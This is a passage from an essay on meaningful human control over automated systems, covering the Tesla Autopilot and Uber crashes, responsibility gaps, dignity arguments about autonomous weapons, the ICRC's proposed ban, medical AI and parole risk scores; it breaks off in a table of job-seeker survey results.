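In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, used the crash to work out what tracking requires of a car.

People usually have several reasons for an action. A driver who steers right may want to leave the motorway, get home, and go to bed early to work well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. The intention to steer or brake is close to the behaviour, the plan to get home safely is more distant, and traffic laws and social values, which other people share, are more distant still.

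The Tesla responded well to near reasons, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. Someone who looked only at the pedals and steering wheel would say the driver was in control.

But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that in two ways. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry, and it kept going when he did not react to its repeated requests to stay alert, although it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. The sensor failure alone could be taken for an ordinary malfunction, but the failure to stop is more revealing because it was part of the design. The car could hand the driving back to a person but could not check whether that person was able to take over.

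It was also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The driver may not have known the limits of the car, or how badly people supervise automation, and the name "Autopilot" probably added to the misunderstanding. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with eleven Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is or feels responsible for ensuring that drivers understand such features.

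Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car should act on a driver's immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Kozlovski illustrates this with a driver called Lucy. The car lets her drive manually when she wants to, but takes over when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because her wish to drive manually then conflicts with her wish to be safe.

This works for Lucy because her distant reasons don't conflict. A driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid hitting a child breaks traffic law in order not to kill someone. Obeying the law and not killing anyone are both distant reasons, so distance alone cannot settle which should prevail.

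### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons a system must track. They may be those of a driver, a designer, a lawmaker or society as a whole. This lets the theory cover many kinds of system, and it lets people gain control of a system without operating it. A city that gives driverless cars their own lanes makes it easier for those cars to respond to everyone's interest in not being run over. But because the theory leaves open whose reasons count, two people can accept it, agree on all the facts about a car, and still disagree about whether the car is under meaningful human control.

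The term "reasons" is also ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because a drug addict has many motivating reasons and responds to them readily. The addict lacks the ability to respond to good reasons, which is the ability that guidance control is about.

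However, if systems must track good reasons, tracking is harder to use to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp shows this with utilitarianism, the view that everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness. For a utilitarian, any moral reason for a car's operator is equally a reason for its designer. A car that responds to such reasons is responding to the designer's reasons as much as the operator's, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which of them is in control.

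He sees three ways defenders of the theory could respond. They could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of the free-will literature. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he prefers.

That last option would make tracking a test of whether the system behaves well and tracing a test of whether somebody is responsible for it. Each condition would then serve a different purpose, much as Davidovic would expect. This also makes better sense of the commander who uses an indiscriminate weapon on purpose. The weapon fails tracking because it does not respond to good reasons, but the commander understands it and is responsible.

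Kozlovski objects that a machine tracking only good reasons could be intolerable. If a gambling addict tells a car to drive to a casino, where the addict will lose a child's college savings, the trip is a terrible idea, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. The car probably should refuse an order to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, so somebody has to decide which reasons it should take into account.

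Wood rejects the tracking condition more broadly, using the example of an office thermostat. A man sets it to 72°F and forgets that a colleague whose medical condition requires a warmer room is coming to visit. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, but it is still under his control, and the failure is his. Wood thinks the same can be true of weapons that nobody supervises after launch. An anti-tank weapon may be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer, but a commander can send it out at night, far from any farm or building site. The limits on place, time and type of target make the weapon an extension of the commander's will, and the commander stays responsible.

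This is less of a disagreement than it seems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and rules around a machine as part of the system, so a weapon together with a commander who keeps it away from farms may well track the relevant reasons. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, although machines that keep learning were Matthias's original concern. For the remaining weapons, Wood assumes that the people using them are competent and acting in good faith.

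### When the reasons run out

Both conditions seem to assume that, once a system has taken in all the relevant reasons, those reasons will favour one action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't.

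Suppose a program recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, when the reasons on balance favour neither. The doctor asks why, and the program cites A's age. That is a reason for choosing A, but there were also reasons for choosing B, and the answer does not explain why the program gave priority to the reasons for A. The doctor could therefore give the family a true explanation that does not justify the choice.

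Here, too, the kinds of responsibility have different requirements. Kozlovski thinks it may be enough to know that the program did not rely on bad reasons, such as race, to decide whether to blame the doctor. To answer for the choice, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. For the choice to be her own, she would also have to share the values behind those trade-offs.

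Designers could make the program decline to recommend anything in such cases, but if the cases are common, that would make it much less useful. Kozlovski offers no solution and thinks that real examples are still needed to show how widespread the problem is. Doctors without software face the same choice and cannot prove that A was the better candidate either, but a doctor can commit herself to a choice and stand by it. That would be a reason to leave such decisions to a person even if the software is just as good at weighing the evidence.

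### Turning the theory into a design

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make tracking and tracing usable for engineers. They proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works. Designers should also specify where a system *ought* to operate. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use.
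2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need suitable and mutually compatible models of the system and its surroundings.
3. **Responsibility in proportion to control.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system can support.
4. **Explicit links.** It should be possible to connect what the AI does to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

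The first property offers an answer to Kozlovski's gambler example, since designers could specify that the car must not interfere with a passenger's choice of destination. The third is the most useful for responsibility, because some violations of it are obvious. In one of the paper's examples, an employer uses software that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. A recruiter in that company would have the authority to change a result but not the knowledge to judge when to do so, and by this test should not be the only one blamed for the result.

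The properties came from brainstorming by engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and designers, not from trials, so they are best read as a checklist. A company can use them to decide what to look for, but not how much ability is enough.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a way to measure tracing. Assessors use a six-point scale to score each person involved with a car on how far they operate it, how involved they are, how well they understand it, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. Assessors then take the highest score anyone received on each measure, and the lowest of those four is the system's score.

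As described, this method could miss the gap that tracing is meant to expose. Suppose the driver and the manufacturer both do well on operation and involvement. The manufacturer scores 6 for understanding the car but 1 for accepting responsibility, and the driver's scores are the reverse. The best score on each is 6, so the car passes, although neither scores well on both. Assessors could avoid this by finding each person's lowest score and then taking the highest of those, which here is 1.

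### The moral crumple zone

Even when it would be unfair to blame anyone, institutions may blame the nearest human operator, who had little power to control the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

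The 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, whose helmsmen had lost track of which station was steering, shows how this can happen. In 2018 the captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial, and so did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors to use the helm. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board instead attributed the accident to a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the bridge team's failures and the use of the steering system's backup manual mode as contributing factors. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the operators' errors more likely.

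The case does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because the captain had some control. He had chosen the steering mode and ordered the change of duties at the helm that set off the confusion. A navy also has good reason to hold captains responsible for their ships, because this gives them a strong motive to prevent accidents. But neither the captain nor the chief had designed the controls or decided how much training the Navy would provide. Punishing them could not fix the controls or the training, and it may have drawn attention away from the people who could.

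A similar thing happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was not blameless, because she had not been watching the road, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself. Kozlovski uses the crash to argue that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition simply by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. It would also have to give that driver the training and the technical means to do the job.

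A rule that somebody must always be responsible can do harm if it is easier to name a person than to give that person control. In that case, assigning responsibility more clearly makes it more likely that someone who lacked control will be blamed.

### Liability without a person in control

An alternative to finding a person who was in control is strict liability, which makes an owner or maker pay even if nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that strict liability requires only a simple causal connection, much less than criminal guilt does. For self-driving cars, Veluwenkamp cites a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to hold all users collectively responsible and have them pay a tax or compulsory insurance.

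Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts some responsibility from the driver to a company. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company must answer to the regulator for the car's behaviour. This gives the company a reason to improve the car. It also makes it harder to blame the driver for failures they could do little to prevent, provided that they get enough warning before they have to take over.

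The law could also treat an algorithm's actions as those of the company that controls it and seeks to benefit from it, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed. In Herbert's case, April would then not have to show that any individual knew about the bias. Discrimination law in many countries already lets people in her position bring a claim against an employer without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

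These rules handle compensation better than human control does. The operator on duty may be unable to pay, and the victim would have to prove that the operator did something wrong. If the purpose of having a human in the loop is to make sure that somebody pays, the human is unnecessary and may even make compensation harder to get by giving the company somebody else to blame.

However, holding a company strictly liable does not condemn anyone for wrongdoing. The company can treat damages as a cost of doing business and pay them without finding out or explaining what went wrong. A family whose child has died may want more than money. A society that wants to punish wrongdoing still needs people who knew enough and could have acted differently, some of whom may be executives or engineers rather than operators.

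### Are responsibility gaps so bad?

Veluwenkamp names several philosophers who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who replied to Sparrow in 2016. They compared weapons with other risky products. Society decides how often a product may fail, and people are to blame if they build or approve one that fails more often. If a weapon stays within a fair limit and still kills someone by mistake, the death may be nobody's fault, but that does not make it wrong to use the weapon.

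People accept this in medicine, where nobody need be to blame when a patient dies from a rare side effect of a properly tested drug. The comparison weakens Sparrow's claim that somebody must answer for every death, but responsibility still falls on those who set the acceptable failure rate and check that the product stays within it. This works only if somebody can measure that rate, which is much harder for a weapon in a war than for a drug in a trial. And unlike most patients, the people whom the weapon may kill by mistake have not agreed to the risk.

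John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and whoever makes them carries guilt. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare people that guilt.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues nevertheless give two reasons to worry about responsibility gaps. Victims may rightly feel resentful if nobody answers for the harm, and people who are not responsible for a system have less motive to prevent it from doing harm. These reasons don't show that someone must be to blame for every harm, but they do apply to Danaher's tragic choices. A hospital that used a program to allocate its last ventilator might spare its doctors some guilt, but somebody would still have chosen how the program ranks patients, and the families could still ask that person to explain the ranking.

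## Does respect for human dignity require a human decision?

Respect for dignity may require a human decision even if safety and compensation do not. A good enough machine could make decisions safer without anyone approving them, and an insurance rule could ensure that somebody pays for its mistakes. But Davidovic noted that someone might object to leaving a medical decision to software even when safety and precision are not at stake, and many opponents of autonomous weapons have the same objection to leaving killing to machines.

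In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, reported that such weapons might be unacceptable partly because "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings", as Righetti et al. (2018) quote him. His report called for national moratoria, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. People who agree with Heyns may have any of three arguments in mind:

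- **The argument from understanding.** A machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes.
- **The argument from reasons.** A justified killing needs somebody who kills for the right reasons, and a machine has no reasons of its own.
- **The argument from objectification.** Letting a machine decide whether a person dies treats that person as a thing.

### Understanding what a death means

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not respect human dignity, even if they protected human life adequately, because they could not fully appreciate the value of a life or the significance of its loss. It adds that understanding this gives most people an innate resistance to killing.

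Language models can now write knowledgeably about grief, so the argument for a human decision has to be about caring that someone dies, not only knowing what death involves. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, appeals to conscience instead. He accepts that a human may have authorised the weapon, but objects that when it kills, nobody "holds that death in conscience".

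Autonomous weapons can't understand or care about the deaths they cause, but neither can the missiles and artillery that armies have used for decades, so by this test autonomous weapons are no worse. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, explains that this has become the standard reply to the dignity argument. Defenders of the argument can answer that a person chose the missile's target. But then what matters is whether someone who understands death made the decision, not what the machine understands, and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also knows that people will die.

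A landmine is a closer comparison, because nobody chooses the person who steps on it. Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept the comparison. Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) counted mines among the precursors of these weapons, and Article 36's *Ban autonomous armed robots* drew a red line that also covered anti-vehicle mines. Their position is consistent, but it makes their objection not specific to AI.

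### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Davidovic cites, argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. To see why that might matter, suppose two soldiers could each shoot an enemy gunner who is about to fire on a village. One would shoot to save the villagers, while the other hates the gunner's ethnic group and has been waiting for an excuse. The village survives either way, but the second killing seems worse.

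If the reasons for an attack matter as well as its results, it would not be enough for a machine to always pick the right target. The machine might respond to every fact that justifies an attack, as the tracking condition requires, without attacking *because* of those facts the way a person does.

One objection is that soldiers often kill out of fear or hatred, and a machine with no reasons may be better than a soldier acting on those motives. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that operating weapons remotely already frees soldiers from many of the pressures that cause such behaviour, without automating the decision to kill. Asaro also argued that if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, it could "just as easily" advise a soldier who then decides.

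The second answer is too optimistic, because a person who reviews a more accurate machine's decisions often adds more errors than they remove. Keeping the soldier in the decision may therefore lead to more civilian deaths, though Asaro could still think it is justified.

The argument from reasons also does not easily explain why the machine's lack of reasons matters when a commander has good ones. A rifle has no reasons either, but this is not seen as an objection to rifles, because the person who fires one has reasons. The argument works only if the machine decides so much that the commander's reasons no longer explain why a particular person was killed.

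### Being treated as a thing

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrates the argument from objectification with a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would happily send in a robot to kill the vermin, but many would balk at sending one to decide which people to kill, even if it was as accurate as a soldier. The argument is that sending the robot expresses contempt for the enemy, as if they were vermin too. Enemy soldiers can make this complaint as much as civilians can, even if the robot would not cause a more painful death.

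Under Asaro's principle, armies owe people an informed and considered human decision about their lives in every use of force. The person deciding needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision.

Asaro based this principle on law as well as morality. Civilians, for example, lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, whether they are taking a direct part depends on whether their actions are likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Judging this takes interpretation. Asaro sees due process as essentially the right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to human understanding, so in his view a machine could not be an acceptable substitute for a human, however well it performed.

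Asaro wrote that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives, but language models now do this routinely. The rest of his case relies on existing law, not on what machines can do. The people who wrote the law of war assumed human decision-makers because there were no others, and their assumption doesn't show that changing the law would be wrong. Two of his opponents, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, said that the moral objection to autonomous weapons comes down to a principle "that one either accepts or does not", and his appeal to existing law only partly answers them.

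Other critics doubt that dignity is a clear enough idea to support a ban. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) names the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who have criticised relying on it, and Kahn quotes a bioethicist's description of dignity as a "useless concept". Kahn's working definition of dignity is a high moral status that people have at least partly because they can govern their own lives. But people who accept this definition could still disagree about whether killing someone with a drone that first checks for a weapon is less respectful than killing them with a shell that lands without warning. The vagueness matters most here, because opponents of autonomous weapons need the idea to be precise enough to settle such comparisons.

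### When the machine would protect people better

Kahn accepts that autonomous weapons may express contempt, but denies that this always rules them out. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture an important position, but expects the only available soldiers to attack civilians on the way. A future autonomous weapon could take the position and distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to send the weapon. If taking the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities, he thinks dignity *requires* it, and the same holds if well-behaved soldiers are available but the weapon would still be more accurate.

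Kahn defends this by distinguishing two levels of dignity. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity, because they damage people's most fundamental ability to direct their own lives. He thinks that failing to protect civilians when one could do so probably violates basic dignity too, while expressing contempt for enemy soldiers violates non-basic dignity. In his view, protecting basic dignity comes first. He concludes that respect for dignity is a reason to keep developing autonomous weapons, although in 2022 he thought they would outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few if any settings.

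The enemy soldiers in Kahn's example would face lethal force either way, so his comparison concerns only the contempt, and calling it a minor violation is less callous than it may seem. A bigger problem is that the example gives the officer only two options. The officer could also send the machine and have a person approve each target, which would satisfy Asaro. Kahn's conclusion follows only where approval would make the attack too slow or less accurate. That is likely to happen more often as the machines improve, which would strengthen his argument.

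### Does public revulsion settle it?

Robert Sparrow, who had earlier objected to autonomous weapons because of responsibility gaps, tried to avoid the dispute over what dignity is. According to Dean, *Robots and respect* (2016) argues that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Societies have different rules for treating a corpse, but breaking the rules of one's own society is still disrespectful. Sparrow thought most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows deep disrespect for that person's life, and that this feeling is reason enough to try to ban such weapons.

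The evidence for such a feeling is fairly weak. Sparrow relied on a 2013 survey in which 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, but the survey had no question about their reasons. In a later survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61% were opposed, and two-thirds of these, or about 40% of all respondents, chose the explanation that machines should not be allowed to kill.

Dean grants that the revulsion is widespread and asks how much it should count. Suppose that an enemy nation believes copper contaminates the soul and begs its opponents not to use copper bullets. If other bullets work equally well, the opponents have some reason to use them, even if the belief is superstition. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, those benefits outweigh that reason. Dean thinks the reason to respect public feeling about autonomous weapons is similarly weak when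 lives are at stake. This seems right, but armies may also want such weapons because they are cheaper or need fewer staff, and public revulsion could outweigh those reasons.

### One target or a box full of targets

Davidovic says most accounts hold that dignity requires a human to be the last link before a killing. If they are right, someone who presses the button but decides nothing is clearly not enough.

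The human decision need not be the last step either. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can dodge threats on its way and continue to its target after losing contact with its operators. Davidovic thinks this falls short of the autonomy that worries people most, in which a weapon picks its own targets. So the demand seems to be that a person must have decided to attack that particular target.

In her 2022 essay, Davidovic questions even that. Suppose an operator sees someone in enemy uniform, in enemy territory, carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base, and decides to attack. Suppose instead that the operator draws a box around the area and has the base's defences attack anyone in it who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, Davidovic doubts that there is a significant moral difference. She is not convinced that there is any moral reason to have a person confirm each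 target unless doing so makes the system work better.

The three arguments from dignity give different verdicts on the box:

| Argument | What a design must provide | Does drawing a box provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A decision-maker who appreciates what the deaths will mean | Yes, though the operator does not know who will die or how many |
| Reasons | A person whose own good reason explains the attack | Yes, as long as the system attacks only the kind of people the operator meant |
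| Objectification | A person who considers each individual before the attack | No, because the operator considers only a description |

Considering the individual can matter even when the data are the same. George Orwell recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a system told to attack enemy soldiers would have fired, because nobody writing its target description would have thought to include an exception for his situation. A test of what "works better" would probably not count Orwell's restraint as a benefit, since sparing a lawful target does not make a weapon more accurate.

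That is a good reason to doubt that the two cases are morally the same, but it applies only if the operator sees the person, has time to think and is free to decline. This is unlikely with twenty seconds for each target, and much ordinary warfare doesn't meet these conditions either. A crew that shells a trench doesn't consider anyone in it individually, and few people think this makes artillery an affront to dignity.

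Someone who objects to the box but not to artillery could say that an artillery crew aims at people it believes are in the trench now, while the box also covers whoever turns up later. This makes the objection a matter of degree. A box active for two minutes is much like an artillery strike, and one active for a month is more like a minefield. A designer who took this objection seriously would limit the area and duration even for a weapon that never misidentified anyone.

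### Should states ban autonomous weapons that target people?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the need to decide how large a box can be or how long it can last. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for such a ban. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty wording that would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president want both this ban and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

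The ICRC's paper mentions ethical concerns, but the reasons it gives for this ban are mostly practical:

- **Violations of the law of war.** The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk of unlawful attack.
- **Use outside war.** Police and security forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.
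- **Spread.** Armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify them.

Machines that recognised surrender reliably would weaken the first reason but not the other two. The practical case therefore does not depend on the argument from objectification, although some supporters of the ban make that argument. JURIST quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

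Concern for dignity also doesn't fully explain the proposed ban. The ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These usually have people inside, and nobody would have considered the crew individually. It may not matter to the crew's dignity that the machine is identifying ships rather than people. The practical reasons explain the distinction better, because a warship remains a military target, while a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon.

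Supporters also point to earlier bans. An ICRC position paper cites those on anti-personnel landmines and on blinding lasers, the second of which was adopted before the lasers were widely used. These bans show that such prohibitions are possible, but they are based on what a weapon does to people. Asaro acknowledged that a ban based on how people decide to use force would be new. Owuamanam compares autonomous weapons to poison and says the law forbids poison because nobody can predict or contain whom it kills. This comparison supports banning unpredictable weapons more than it supports banning reliable ones.

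After the Geneva conference ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) called on the world to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Medical decisions

In medicine, too, people who call for human control usually don't say what it is for, whether dignity or anything else. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* supports Davidovic's complaint. It found 124 passages in its sample that gave no purpose for human control, while the two most common purposes, complying with ethical or legal norms and assigning responsibility, appeared in 23 and 22 passages.

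Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, do state a purpose for human control. They build on the view of the physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma that medicine has an "internal morality" that comes from its aim, the good of the sick person. On this view, a doctor has to work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what *should* be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two, but deciding what should be done means combining the evidence with the patient's values and circumstances, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues think only a moral agent can do.

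They list three responsibilities of a doctor that they think AI cannot bear: justifying why a treatment is right for this patient and not merely likely to work, responding to the patient's suffering as another human being, and recognising when a standard rule does not fit the case. These roughly match the arguments from reasons, objectification and understanding.

Suppose a program estimates that a patient on a ventilator has a 3% chance of leaving intensive care alive. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a doctor who refuses without justification to use a tool that reduces errors is failing professionally. But they distinguish a duty to use an accurate tool from a duty to defer to it. The 3% estimate does not determine whether to continue treatment for another week so that the patient's daughter can get there.

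Their first requirement for meaningful human control is that doctors may set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or the doctor's own professional assessment. The case for letting patients' values prevail is strong, but a doctor who relies on their own assessment to overrule a more accurate diagnosis may be adding an error. Dignity does not obviously require a human to estimate the 3%. If dignity comes from people's ability to govern their own lives, as Kahn suggests, the most important human decision in end-of-life care is the patient's, whenever the patient can make one.

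Some patients might even prefer a machine. Omeljančiuk and colleagues acknowledge that patients may find a chatbot more empathic than a doctor, but they consider trust in the chatbot misplaced because software has no obligation to the patient. A doctor can explain this to patients, but if they still prefer the software's advice, overriding that informed preference seems inconsistent with respecting their dignity.

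Rationing scarce treatment is different, because close attention to one patient can be unfair to the others. A doctor sitting beside someone who needs a kidney does not see everyone else on the waiting list. Equal respect may require applying the same rule to everyone, which software can do well. Dignity here seems to require that people choose the rule and decide how to respond when a patient says it overlooks something important about their case.

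### Benefits, evictions and accusations

Asaro thought similar arguments might apply when automated systems deny people other rights, for instance by evicting them, deporting them or refusing them healthcare. Owuamanam sees the same disrespect in humanitarian work when a database reduces a refugee to a piece of data.

Requiring a human for every automated decision about a person would be excessive. Few people would feel insulted when a computer starts paying their pension on the right birthday. The objection to automation is stronger when the decision denies a person something they need, and stronger still when it is a judgment of their character. Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of fraud. Apart from the system's high error rate, everyone accused, including those who had cheated, could complain that the state had called them dishonest without anyone listening to them.

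A benefits agency could let software approve claims but send refusals and accusations to an official who talks to the claimant and can change the result. Unlike an attack, a refusal can often wait for that conversation, and the agency can reverse it later if the official was wrong. But the conversation should usually come before the penalty takes effect. Some of the people in Michigan lost their homes, and a hearing years later could not restore those homes even if it returned their money.

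## Does human control give people a say in automated decisions, and reason to trust them?

An official who hears a claimant out before refusing a benefit shows respect but still makes the decision. Some advocates of human control want the person affected to have some control too. Davidovic calls this purpose democratic engagement and consent. The remaining purpose she identifies, trust in institutions, also concerns the public.

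### An accurate score that nobody can question

Suppose a parole board uses a program that predicts whether prisoners will be arrested again after release. The program is wrong about 200 prisoners in every 1,000, while the board on its own was wrong about 300. On safety grounds, the board should use the program. But a prisoner with a high score may be one of the 200, and if he cannot find out how the program calculated his score, he cannot show that it is wrong.

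He might have several objections. The program may have counted a conviction that belongs to someone else. It may use correct facts but leave out something important, such as a stroke that has left him unable to walk. Or he may accept the prediction but argue that it is a bad reason to keep him in prison, because the police in his neighbourhood arrest people for things they ignore elsewhere. He can make the first objection only if he can see his data, and the second only if he knows which factors the program uses. The third requires someone with the authority to change how the board uses the score.

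A New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported that a high score from COMPAS, the program that Wisconsin judges use in sentencing, had counted against him. Rodríguez found a mistake in the answers used to calculate the score but could not find out how much it had mattered, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. The board members were humans in the loop with full authority to release him, but their authority did not help him challenge the score.

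Contesting a decision is a form of control, because it lets people change the result without operating the program. It may also make decisions more accurate, since prisoners know things about themselves that the board doesn't. But dangerous prisoners will challenge their scores too, and some will succeed, so the overall effect on accuracy could be positive or negative. The argument from fairness doesn't depend on that effect, because people whom the state keeps in prison can reasonably demand to know why and to have a chance to reply, even if the state is usually right.

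Consent is harder to obtain. A prisoner who has to stay in prison if he refuses to be scored isn't really free to refuse. Job applicants have more choice, but often not much. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, point out that New York City makes employers tell candidates how to request an alternative to automated screening, but does not make them provide one. People also put up with systems they doubt. The 1,919 American job seekers in the study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer therefore can't take many applications as evidence of consent.

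### Judges who could be judged

Even if a prisoner could challenge everything about his score, a program might be the one to hear the challenge. The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that something important would then be missing. In a democracy, they wrote, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, a condition they call role-reversibility. A favourable review by the law professor Frank Pasquale on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, sets out their argument, which goes roughly like this:

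1. Citizens of a democracy impose laws on themselves, so they are jointly responsible for judging people under those laws.
2. A judge therefore applies to someone else a rule that also binds the judge, and the two could have been in each other's places.
3. This is true only of a judge who could undergo the same process and suffer its effects.
4. A machine cannot experience prison, or the loss of an income, as a person does.
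5. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would do so more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also accept practical arguments for human judges, such as the poor quality of the data that legal software learns from. But they argue that role-reversibility "still has intrinsic value" even if it doesn't improve accuracy and better software makes all of these arguments obsolete. Their model is the jury, whose members may be no better than officials at telling right from wrong but respond to the case as fellow human beings. This makes the trial a democratic act even when a judge alone would have reached the same verdict.

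The argument combines two ideas. The first is that people who could go to prison themselves will take the decision to imprison someone more seriously. This is partly a claim about how carefully judges decide, so it would be weaker if a machine weighed every case more carefully than a tired judge does. The second is that citizens should answer to each other as equals and not to something outside their community. Better machines do not weaken this second idea, so the argument can still hold if machines improve.

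One objection is that judges are rarely in the position of the people they judge. A well-paid judge is very unlikely ever to seek parole or depend on disability benefits. Defenders can reply that what matters is whether the same law applies to the judge, who can be prosecuted for drunk driving like anyone else. This reply works for criminal law but not for immigration law, because a judge who is a citizen cannot be deported. It also gives little support to the idea that judges will take prison seriously, since a remote chance of going there may not influence them much.

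Another objection is that citizens could vote to let a program judge everyone, including the legislators who approved it and the engineers who built it. Roles would then be reversible in the sense that the people who made the rules would be subject to them. The case for a human judge is strongest where the rules leave the most to judgment. Few people think speed cameras are undemocratic, but a camera only measures a car's speed. A parole board has to predict a person's behavior from their past and decide how much risk the public should bear.

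Appeals can also be automated. A program could read a prisoner's statement, remove the conviction that belongs to someone else and recalculate the score in seconds, while a human appeal might take months. Many people might prefer this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A language model could also consider an argument that the rule is unjust, but somebody would have to let it depart from the rule, and the prisoner would not be making the argument to a fellow citizen.

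People may therefore not always need a human to contest a decision, but role-reversibility requires one. Davidovic cites Brennan-Marquez and Henderson in support of democratic engagement and consent. Yet someone who accepts their argument would need a different arrangement from someone who only wants errors corrected on request. Having a clerk take the prisoner's statement and pass it to a machine would not provide role-reversibility. Pasquale cites the American legal principle that the person who hears a case must also decide it.

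### Do people find decisions fairer when a human takes part?

In a 2018 Pew survey cited by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of Americans found automated risk scoring for parole unacceptable. That figure alone does not show whether they worried about errors or thought people deserve a hearing. Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these concerns. Each job seeker chose eight times between two hiring systems, which varied randomly in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, who made the decision, and what applicants could do about it.

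| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that an applicant chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after seeing the AI's suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
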